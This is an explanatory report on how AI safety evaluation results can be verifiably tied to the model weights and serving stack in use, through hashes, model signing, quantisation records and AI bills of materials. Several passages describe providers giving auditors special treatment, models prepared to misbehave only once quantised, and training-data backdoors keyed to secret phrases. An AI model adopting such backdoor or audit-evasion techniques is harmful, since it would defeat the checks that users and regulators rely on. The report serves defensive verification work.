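# Tying AI evaluation results to the model weights and serving stack in use

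## What has to match for an evaluation to describe the model in use

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack, or whether it will do so when asked. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests and publish the results, which others use to decide whether to buy, permit or insure a product. Each test covers one set of model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model computes) running on one arrangement of software and hardware on one date, and the product can change the next day. Tying an evaluation to a deployed system means giving outsiders a way to check that the system in use is the one the evaluator tested, or close enough to it. The methods are new, and according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute,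 consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Suppose a developer reports in March that its model refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 97 per cent. In June, a company builds a homework helper that uses a model of the same name through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Does the 97 per cent describe the homework helper?

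The March result describes the model in use in June only if several conditions hold. The model's name must still point to the weights the developer tested. The machines must run those weights at the precision used in the March test, or at one that doesn't affect refusals. If a filter accounted for 200 of the 970 refusals, it must still be running in June. And the company's own instructions to the model ("you are a friendly tutor who always helps") must not undo the refusals the developer measured.

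### The inputs to a result

Written as a function, the refusal rate R looks like this:

R = (1/n) × Σ g(yᵢ), with each reply yᵢ drawn from P(y | xᵢ, c)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the n test questions, and the configuration c is everything that takes part in producing a reply. P(y | x, c) is the probability that this configuration gives reply y to question x. The scorer g returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Each reply is a draw from this distribution because most systems choose their words partly at random.

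| Input | What it is | How it could move the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine what the model computes. One fixed version is a snapshot, or checkpoint. | Further training makes the model more willing to comply, or less. |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model reads. The template adds markers that show who is speaking. | A wrong marker can make a user's message look like the model's own words. |
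| Number format | The precision at which the machine stores and computes the model's numbers. Quantisation lowers it to save memory and time. | Rounding tips a borderline request from refusal to compliance, or back. |
| Engine and hardware | The software that loads the weights and generates text, and the chips underneath. | Two engines add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. |
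| Sampling settings | The rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities, and the limit on reply length. | More randomness gives a rare harmful reply more chances to appear. |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's message. | "Always help" pulls one way, "decline medical questions" the other. |
| Filters | Separate programs that block or rewrite requests and replies. | A blocked request may count as a refusal though it never reached the model. |
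| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as web search or a code runner. | A model that will not write out a recipe may fetch a page that has one. |
| Test questions | The requests that make up the evaluation. | Blunt requests may draw more refusals than disguised ones. |
| Test software | The program that sends the questions and stores the replies. | It may drop a request that timed out, or count it as a refusal. |
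| Scorer | The rule, person or second model that judges each reply. | A reply that apologises and then complies can pass a keyword rule as a refusal. |

Everything from the weights down to the tools belongs to c. The test questions, test software and scorer are the measuring instrument. The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user. It also includes routing, the rules that decide which machine, and sometimes which model, answers a request. A laboratory test may not include routing.

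Some of these inputs are easy to overlook. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) counts the inference engine as an input, defining it as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model and generate completions. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asks for finer detail, including the exact bytes of the template, the driver versions, the number of chips and the revision of the scorer. Verma calls inference results "conditional measurements", meaning that a score belongs to a stated set of conditions and is hard to interpret without them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the governments' evaluation bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks for less. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, all relevant settings and whether safeguards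 were on.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a coarser formula for deployed behaviour, B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S is the scaffolding of prompts, memory, tools and interface, and C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose oversight. It describes two hypothetical clinical assistants with identical weights, which no test of M alone can tell apart. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other first asks for the patient's history, current medications and allergies, and doesn't answer until it has them.

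Even when the configuration c matches perfectly, the inputs differ, because pupils do not send the developer's 1,000 test questions. It therefore remains open whether the test result predicts behaviour in real use, a question evaluators call external validity.

### Three meanings of "the same"

The strictest standard requires June's configuration to match March's bit for bit. Stored files must be identical, and replies must contain the same tokens in the same order. Verma reserves exact matching of replies for jobs such as tracing bugs and forensic audits, because repeating a reply exactly requires a record even of the other requests the machine was processing at the same time.

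A hash can be used to check whether two files are identical, bit for bit. A hash function computes a short string from a file of any size; the widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one bit anywhere in 140 gigabytes of weights gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the original one. Two people who each hold a copy can therefore compare 64 characters instead of 140 gigabytes, and a developer can sign a list of hashes to vouch for a whole release. A developer can also commit to a secret file m by hashing it with a random number r and publishing the result. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, write this commitment as c = Hash(m‖r), where c is the published string, not a configuration. The weights stay private, but the developer cannot swap them later without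 detection. However, a hash doesn't show how much two files differ, so a harmless re-save and an act of sabotage look equally different. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, also point out that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the training that produced it.

A looser standard is that the outputs have the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) states this as P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for the prompts x that a user cares about, where P is the output distribution of a trusted reference and Q is that of whatever the API runs. Because replies are sampled, two replies to the same prompt can differ in every word even when the distributions are identical.

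An even looser standard requires only that June's system support the same safety conclusion as March's result, for example that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of harmful requests.

The homework helper could meet one standard and fail another. If the host saves the weights as four files instead of one, the hashes change but the distribution of outputs stays the same. If the host leaves the file unchanged and the company adds the instruction "you always help", the hashes still match, but refusals might fall to 80 per cent. A quantised copy might phrase its refusals differently, which shifts the distribution, and still refuse 97 per cent of the requests. The evaluation's conclusion would then hold even though the copy meets neither of the stricter standards.

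The verdict can change even when the distribution does not. Suppose the true chance of refusal is 95.2 per cent on every question and the buyer requires 95. On 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 of a point either way, so roughly one run in three falls below the buyer's threshold. Equal totals can also hide changes in behaviour. A quantised copy might refuse all 30 requests that the original answered and answer 30 others that the original refused. The refusal rate stays at 97 per cent, but if those 30 new answers all concern nerve agents, the conclusion should not be treated as the same. Verma therefore wants comparisons made item by item, with counts of the changes in each direction.

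### The chain from result to reply

Whichever standard applies, a claim about the homework helper depends on three links between the published number and the words on a pupil's screen. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the legal term "chain of custody" for this connection.

An evaluation result has to be traceable to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model with an identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "snapshot binding" for cases where the evaluation document names an unchanging identifier that a customer can call. A result can't be traced to a snapshot if the report gives only a family name such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, or mixes scores from several snapshots without saying which snapshot produced each score.

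To tie the snapshot to the serving stack, someone must show that the provider's machines loaded that snapshot, in a known number format, behind known prompts and filters. Model names are a weak guide because many are aliases, which the provider can point at a new snapshot at any time. Quantisation also produces a different artefact (any stored file that can be identified exactly) under the same name, as Cesarano and Monperrus note.

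Finally, the reply has to come from the serving stack that was tested. A provider might run the tested configuration on most of its machines but answer a particular user from a machine with a different configuration. The model name returned with the reply does not prove which configuration produced it, because the provider's own software fills in that name.

A binding is a link that an outside party can check. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered a binding all the way from a reply to the evaluation of the model that produced it.

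### What could break the chain

How much proof is needed to link an evaluation to the model in use depends on which problems the proof must rule out. The mildest is honest error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists the usual causes as a poor choice of quantisation, a bug in the engine, a misconfigured template, or a change of settings at the provider. Errors can also occur without anyone touching the system. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic migration of model files changed the weights behind two arms of the comparison halfway through a run. Good records catch these errors because nobody is trying to falsify the records.

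Cost-cutting substitution is harder to deal with because the provider has a reason not to disclose it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as running an alternative model while claiming to run the specified one, intentionally or not. The alternative may be a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy or another company's model. The obvious motive is to save memory and computing time, though a provider may also be moving requests off an overloaded machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds the case of a customer who pays for a specially trained model and receives the ordinary base model.

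Guo and colleagues assume a "rational and economically motivated" provider that never spends more in order to deceive, misbehaves on at least 10 per cent of requests, and cannot tell an auditor's requests from anyone else's. Such a provider is predictable, and spot checks work well against it. If each check were perfect, the chance that 50 random checks would all miss the cheating is at most 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent.

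Those assumptions fail if a provider deliberately deceives auditors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that gives auditors different answers from those it gives genuine users. Its example comes from outside language models: Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. Even thousands of spot checks prove little against such a provider, since each one may get special treatment. A hash reported by the provider also proves little, because the provider can publish the correct hash and load other weights.

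### Who needs the link, and what they can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. It grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust, from heavy reliance on what the company provides to a level that rules out materially significant deception. Most of these groups are far from having that top level of assurance.

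A customer sees text, a model name and sometimes the probabilities of the output tokens. If the weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy and compare its outputs with the provider's. Otherwise, the customer can only compare the outputs with earlier answers from the same provider.

Auditors get more access, but the company sets the terms. When the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint, to a version labelled "railfree" and to the model's raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. An evaluator can use API access to test behaviour, but not to compute a hash of the weights.

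Regulators can demand documents, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep them. But a document records what the company says about its system at the time of writing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key condition fails. This requires someone to be able to tell when a condition has failed.

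Incident investigators may start work weeks after a harmful reply, when the configuration that produced it may no longer exist, so they depend on what the operator recorded at the time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the report on an openly released model for Indian languages, advises operators to log the model version, quantisation, template and decoding settings for incident investigations. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* calls for a provenance record with every response, because a single entry at start-up would have missed the file migration in the security experiment.

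## Identifying weights by hash and signature

A hash identifies a file exactly, but it doesn't show where the file came from. An intruder who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. Publishers therefore sign their hashes with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. NVIDIA, IBM and Google have all adopted the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any format and size.

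### From files to a signature

The procedure has five steps.

1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, so that one signature covers every line. The signature goes into a separate file, and the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the publisher signs through Sigstore, a free public signing service, Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log.
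5. Before loading the model, the user's tool checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix files from different releases. For example, the weights from a March release and the tokenizer from a June release would each pass signature verification, even though nobody had tested them together.

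The publisher and the user must also hash in the same way, or unaltered copies will fail verification. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool by default computes one SHA-256 hash per file and skips only Git's housekeeping files. Publishers can exclude other files, or split large ones into one-gigabyte pieces to hash them on several processor cores at once.

Hashing is the slow step, since the computer has to read every byte. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. If each of those parameters takes four bytes, hashing a 140-gigabyte model at that speed would take about ten minutes. A single check after the download would miss any later changes to the files on disk. *Sentry* cites the case of an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from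 the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking again just before loading the model from disk into memory. The system in *Sentry* hashes the weights on the graphics processor as they arrive, up to 269 times faster than the conventional method used for comparison.

### Signing with a key or with an account

In key-based signing, the publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A certificate from an authority confirms who owns the public key, which helps users trust it. The weak point is the private key, which may stay in use for years, because anyone who steals a copy can sign altered models in the publisher's name.

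Identity-based signing removes the need for a long-lived key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the signer first logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the public log, and the signature file includes proof that they are in the log. Because the log entry is timestamped, a user can still confirm years later that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

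Users must decide in advance whose signature they expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can put a valid signature on a doctored model. The verification command in Red Hat's *Model Transparency* therefore takes the expected account and login provider as inputs. The log doesn't stop a rogue employee from signing a model, but it makes the signature public, so the company can spot a release it never approved if someone is watching the log.

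### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the March model signs a folder of six files: three weight files, a tokenizer, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a prompt template. The table shows the manifest with invented hashes, cut to four characters. The root hash in the last row is computed from all the others, so other documents can use it to refer to the whole model.

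| File | Signed in March | One weight changed | Template edited | Saved as GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | – |
| weights-2.safetensors | 9c04 | **e7b2** | 9c04 | – |
| weights-3.safetensors | 51de | 51de | 51de | – |
| tokenizer.json | a860 | a860 | a860 | – |
| config.json | 07cb | 07cb | 07cb | – |
| chat_template.jinja | d21f | d21f | **4b95** | – |
| model.gguf | – | – | – | **c6e8** |
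| Root hash | 18f7 | **b03a** | **6ed9** | **f254** |

Changing one weight changes the hash of its file, and therefore the root hash. The mismatch shows the user which file changed, but the tool can't identify the tensor (one of the blocks of numbers that make up the weights). Sigstore mentions identifying individual tensors only as a possible future feature.

When only the template changes, all three weight files still match. Someone who compared only the weights would conclude that the model was the same, even though the template affects every conversation. Comparing the full manifest reveals the edit. However, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, and that people there treat templates and configuration files as code they can edit freely.

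The last column shows the same numbers in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, followed by the raw numbers. GGUF arranges its header differently and stores the tokenizer and template in the same file as the weights. For Llama-family models, the converter also reorders some rows of the weights, according to *modelDNA* (2026). All six hashes differ from the originals, although the model computes the same thing as before.

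A hash can be too strict, because a harmless conversion breaks the match. It can also be too loose, because it doesn't cover anything outside the folder, which is normally where the system prompt, filters, engine and sampling settings are. Since OMS can cover any file, a provider could sign some of these, such as its system prompt and engine settings, together with the weights.

### Linking a quantised copy to its parent

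This strictness causes the most trouble with quantised copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) observes that people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantised file, while the developer's signature covers the full-precision original. The third party who usually makes the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who published the copy, and a dishonest converter can sign a doctored file.

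A signed record of the conversion could connect the two files. Sharif (2026) proposes a format for one in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The record holds the hash of the original weights, the quantisation method, the name and hash of the conversion tool, the hash of the result and the rounding error in each layer. It also holds the hash of the preceding record, so a reader can trace the copy back to the original. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies the idea to the whole life of a model, from data to deployment, so that a verifier can detect missing or out-of-order steps.

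Such a record is still only the converter's word. To check it, someone has to repeat the conversion and arrive at the same hash. Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantised file and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each tensor, C is a file of calibration statistics showing which weights matter most, and M is the tokenizer, template and other metadata. E is the software and hardware that ran the conversion. It matters because, depending on the chip and compiler, a program may compute a × b + c in one operation that rounds once or in two that round separately. Quantisation searches for the scaling factor that loses the least accuracy, and where two candidates nearly tie, the rounding decides between them. Two honest conversions of the same weights can therefore give different files.

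Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model hub Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained GGUF model files. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record alone. The original weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of them, but none recorded E, for which GGUF has no field. A checker could still reproduce at least three of the files by guessing the missing settings.

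They then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories of Qwen models. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one. Once they added the exact recipe and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. In the one repository where they tested the step before quantisation, they converted the developer's checkpoint to 16-bit GGUF and got the published file exactly. When they recomputed the calibration statistics for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Whoever converts the model therefore has to publish the calibration file itself and put its hash in the record, which Sharif's format doesn't require.

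This looks fixable for new files. With one compiler setting, quantisation gave identical results on both platforms Liu and Tsai compared. In the one model they checked, the setting raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06 per cent, which is within the noise. They want converters to sign all five inputs, and independent rebuilders to repeat the conversion and post the outcome in a public log. Ordinary users could then look up the result instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

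When there is no record of a model's origin, statistics can still suggest its parent model. *modelDNA* compares samples of the weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A high score is good evidence of ancestry, but comparing samples can't rule out a small deliberate edit.

Even a perfect link between a derived model and its parent doesn't show that the parent's test results apply to the derived model. Quantisation can change behaviour by accident, and Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which someone prepares a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. An honest converter would then produce a harmful copy even though every hash matched.

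### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key or account vouched for exactly these bits. The same method works for other claims, and CoSAI's examples include signed statements about how a model was made and how it scored on a test. An evaluator could sign the statement "the model with root hash 18f7 refused 970 of 1,000 requests", and anyone with the files could confirm that the result refers to them. This would tie a result to a snapshot about as tightly as any method can. The evaluator would still have to include the rest of the configuration in the statement, because the root hash covers only the folder.

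The evaluator's statement can use the same format as the developer's signature. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines this format, which pairs the names and hashes of some files, called the subject, with a claim about them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's site, ralphbean argues that the statement and the signature should stay in separate files. Evaluations and audits keep arriving after a release, and if the developer's signature covered a growing list of them, each addition would invalidate it.

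A signature can be valid even if the signed claim is false, for example because the evaluator miscounted the refusals. CoSAI warns that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and gives no information about safety beyond what the signer chooses to claim. A signature alone also doesn't show how the developer made the weights. Google, which helped build the signing tool, assumes in its account that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an insider alters the weights between training and signing, the developer will sign the altered version, which is why CoSAI wants developers to sign as early as possible and again at publication.

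Nor does a signature show what a remote server has loaded, which only attested hardware or cryptographic proofs can address directly.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models with a company account, though IBM's *Signature verification* labels the feature experimental. Google's hub Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs each model with the uploader's account during upload (OpenSSF, *Case Study*, 2025). Such a signature shows who uploaded the files, but not that they are the ones training produced.

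*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face scanned uploads for malicious code and marked clean ones "Safe", while TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub did no systematic scanning. A malware scan can't show whether the weights are the ones an evaluator tested.

Signatures also depend on version names that keep referring to the same files. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how a company running one of NVIDIA's packaged models can find the right signature. A 64-character profile ID leads to a version tag such as "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which leads to the signed files. But a tag is just a name someone chose, and the example in the instructions starts from a package tagged "latest", a label that publishers routinely move to newer releases. A host could instead use a hash of the packaged files as the version identifier. Any change to the files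 would then produce a new identifier, so an evaluation that cited the old one could not become attached to different weights.

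## Bills of materials for models and training data

A signed manifest covers one folder of files, but the homework helper also needs an inference engine, graphics drivers, a web framework and hundreds of smaller packages, mostly written by third parties. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components, and it is most useful in an emergency. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, attackers got into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. A company with SBOMs could search them for the bad version and know within minutes which of its products contained it, instead of having to inspect each product.

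Bills of materials for AI systems are long. Cesarano and Monperrus picked 48 open-source projects that could together make up an AI system, traced their dependencies, and counted 11,508 packages.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published the current baseline for ordinary software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. Eight of its data fields describe a component, including its name, version, producer, hash and dependencies. Nine more describe the inventory itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool. If the list is complete, recipients should also be able to conclude that a flaw in an unlisted package doesn't affect them.

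### The G7 elements for AI

A model adds components that ordinary package managers don't track, above all weights and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" (also called an AIBOM), which supplements the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that its Italian and German counterparts negotiated the text and that it is likely to change as AI does. The voluntary list has 50 elements in seven clusters, though Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

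| Cluster | Elements | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory's author, signature, date and tool, and which components include or derive from which |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer, version, date, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, date, producer, description, hash, architecture, training methods, licence, links |
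| Datasets | 10 | Name, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls such as filters, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operational figures such as uptime |

The model hash matters most for tying an evaluation to a model, but its definition is loose. The definition comes from ordinary software and refers to an "executable component artifact", although weights are not strictly executable. The accompanying example allows a hash of the weights, of the model file or of "other model related artifacts", so an author who hashed only the configuration file would arguably comply. An author without access to the file should enter "unknown". A company that rents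 a model through an API never has the file, so it would correctly enter "unknown" for the component that matters most to its product.

The model version is whatever identifier the producer uses, and it can also be "unknown". A timestamp records the latest update. If a provider points an alias at a new snapshot without telling anyone, the version and timestamp in the customer's inventory both become wrong, and the customer has no way to notice.

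A model's lineage, meaning which model it descends from, has no element of its own. It belongs in the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations, where an author can name the parent model but is not asked for the parent's hash. An author can also use the metadata cluster to record that one component largely derives from another, and could list parent and child separately, each with its hash. The text never mentions quantisation, the most common way for a served model to differ from the one its developer released.

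For datasets, the elements include a hash of the dataset file and a provenance entry covering sources, collection methods, processing and labelling. The cluster covers evaluation datasets as well as training data, so an author could record the hash of the 1,000 test questions, and a second evaluator could use it to confirm that they had the same questions.

The infrastructure cluster can include the inference engine, drivers and chips, and filters fit under security controls. No element is specifically for the system prompt, the sampling settings or the number format, so two homework helpers that give the model opposite instructions could have identical inventories.

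A refusal rate would go under "security metrics", if anywhere. Neither of the two performance elements covers which snapshot the author measured, when, or with what test. Suppose the developer's March inventory lists root hash 18f7 and a refusal rate of 97 per cent. In June the developer retrains the model and enters the new hash, b03a, but leaves the refusal rate unchanged. The June inventory is complete, well formed and validly signed, but its refusal rate was measured on the old weights. Adding a field for the hash of the tested files would make the mistake visible. An author can already link to an evaluator's signed statement about 18f7 under "external references", but the G7 text doesn't call for one.

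### What the general rules leave out

Under CISA's July rules, an author who leaves a field empty must state whether the value is unknown or withheld. The G7 elements for hash and version allow only "unknown". CISA's distinction is useful here because a provider that serves its own model knows the hash, so it would have to mark an empty hash field "withheld". The rules allow recipients to treat an inventory that withholds essential data as incomplete.

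The same rules let authors leave out files that aren't code. Weights in the safetensors format are numbers with a header, so an SBOM can omit them and still comply. If someone later finds a backdoor in a particular checkpoint, anyone who searches such SBOMs for that checkpoint will find no match and may wrongly conclude that their products don't contain it.

CISA leaves cloud services and AI for further work. Every new version of a program should come with a new SBOM, but a cloud service may change so often that the inventories would overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. CISA mentions, as one option, an interface that customers can query for a snapshot of the current components. For AI, it adds no elements and refers readers to the G7 text. It also doesn't cover how to check whether an SBOM is accurate, so a validly signed inventory may still contain false entries.

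### Two inventories for the homework helper

Suppose the company could build the helper on an open-weight model run on its own machines, or on a model available only through an API. The invented values below show how it might fill in some of the G7 elements in each case.

| Element | Open-weight model | API-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release 1.1 | "tutor-large", an alias |
| Model timestamp | 4 March | Unknown |
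| Model hash | 18f7 | Unknown |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from a base model, hash 5a90 | Unknown |
| Training dataset hash | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training data provenance | "Public web pages and licensed sources" | "Public web pages and licensed sources" |
| Test question hash | 62bd | 62bd |
| Infrastructure software | Engine and driver, with versions | Client library; the rest unknown |
| Infrastructure hardware | Link to a list of the company's servers | Unknown |
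| Security controls | The company's input filter | The company's input filter; the provider's unknown |
| Security metrics | Refused 970 of 1,000 | Refused 970 of 1,000 |

The API column is blank in the rows that would show whether the model had changed. The provider could fill in some of them, but the customer couldn't check the entries. The training data rows are as sparse for open-weight models as for API models, because a developer can release weights without releasing the training data.

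Both columns report the refusal rate, but only the left-hand inventory lets an auditor repeat the test on the same model. The auditor can fetch the files, confirm that they hash to 18f7 and ask the 1,000 questions again. An auditor with the right-hand inventory can only question the model currently called "tutor-large", which may not be the one that was evaluated.

### The formats, and what goes into them

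Most SBOM data is in one of two open formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both now support AI to some extent. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) objects that SPDX has no proper schema for datasets and treats them as generic files, but *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) says that SPDX 3.0 has built-in profiles for AI and for datasets. The objection is probably about the older version, since the field names that *TAIBOM* lists look like those of SPDX 2. CycloneDX can list a dataset as a component with a hash, but Safronov and colleagues found no systematic way in it to link a dataset to the particular model trained on it.

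In October 2025, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with their own list of 41 fields in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*. SPDX 3.0 had counterparts for model identity, licences and benchmark summaries, while CycloneDX 1.6 covered little beyond basic identity. Neither had standard elements for quantisation, adapters (small add-on sets of weights) or tokenizer fingerprints.

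Filling in a bill of materials is harder than designing its format. Pepe and D'Amici say that few tools do this automatically. Their own tool combines a language model with rules for mining project records, so someone should presumably check its entries.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the largest test of what such tools find, reported in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They filtered 2.9 million model records on Hugging Face to the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and ran an open-source generator on each. The generator reads what the publisher has posted, writes a CycloneDX inventory and scores its completeness out of 100. The required fields were always complete, but they cover only the minimal structure needed to identify a model. Entries on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were weak or missing. Because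 the researchers generated all the inventories themselves, the study measures how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers issue inventories.

### Prototypes that check the entries

An inventory compiled from a publisher's description repeats any errors in that description, so several research groups have tried to attach evidence to the entries.

TAIBOM, from Oxford University and the company NquiringMinds, gives every component a signed hash and links the records. The record of a running system links to its code and configuration, the configuration links to the weights, and further links lead back to the training code and each dataset. The record of the tested system, between training and deployment, would be a natural place to attach a safety evaluation.

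Safronov and colleagues support the design with four use cases but report no measurements, so how well it works at scale is unknown. Hashes can only partly support one of the use cases, detecting poisoned training data, because data that an attacker poisoned before the signing will pass every check. No procedure exists yet for withdrawing the signatures on everything built from a dataset later found to be bad.

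Nathanson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed AIRS after finding problems with a detailed, ten-category inventory they had designed. Many of its entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. When they filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on the laboratory's internal platform, many of the questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to check. They concluded that a form should cover what someone can verify, and built a scanner that produces the evidence itself.

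In a test on a 4-bit copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the scanner let an intact weight file through. It blocked a file with a single changed byte and another in a format that can hide malicious code. That part works, though it is ordinary hash checking and file screening.

The behavioural part is much weaker. One probe looked for signs that particular texts had been in the training data by testing whether the model predicted them unusually well. With 30 items, it scored 0.646 on contaminated material and 0.512 on a control, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even on the control, its detection rate was 27 per cent at a setting meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, which suggests that 30 items are too few to show much. Nathanson and colleagues recommend such probes only for triage.

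Unlike the G7 elements, AIRS requires a hash for every file, and its scanner checks the hashes and probes the model in one workflow, so a reader should be able to tell which files a probe result describes. However, AIRS only recommends including benchmark results from elsewhere, and the settings used to obtain them are optional.

### Training data

A hash of the weights is enough to tie a result to a snapshot, whatever data the model was trained on. But the training data affect what the result means. If the 1,000 test questions were in the training set, the model may have learned to refuse those questions and few others. If somebody planted training examples that make the model misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, the evaluators probably never typed that phrase and so missed the misbehavior.

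The simplest case is a fixed dataset in one place. The owner can hash it piece by piece, as for a folder of weights, but a large dataset can take a long time. At the speed that *Sentry* reported for hashing GPT2-XL, one machine would take about seven weeks to hash a petabyte (a million gigabytes), though the work is easy to divide among many machines. Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the data. That would catch wholesale replacement but would probably miss a careful attacker's changes. If the attacker alters one piece and a checker hashes 1 per cent of the pieces, the checker misses the change 99 times in 100. Small changes can be enough to install a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work in which contaminating 0.01 per cent of the training set for an image-and-text model did so.

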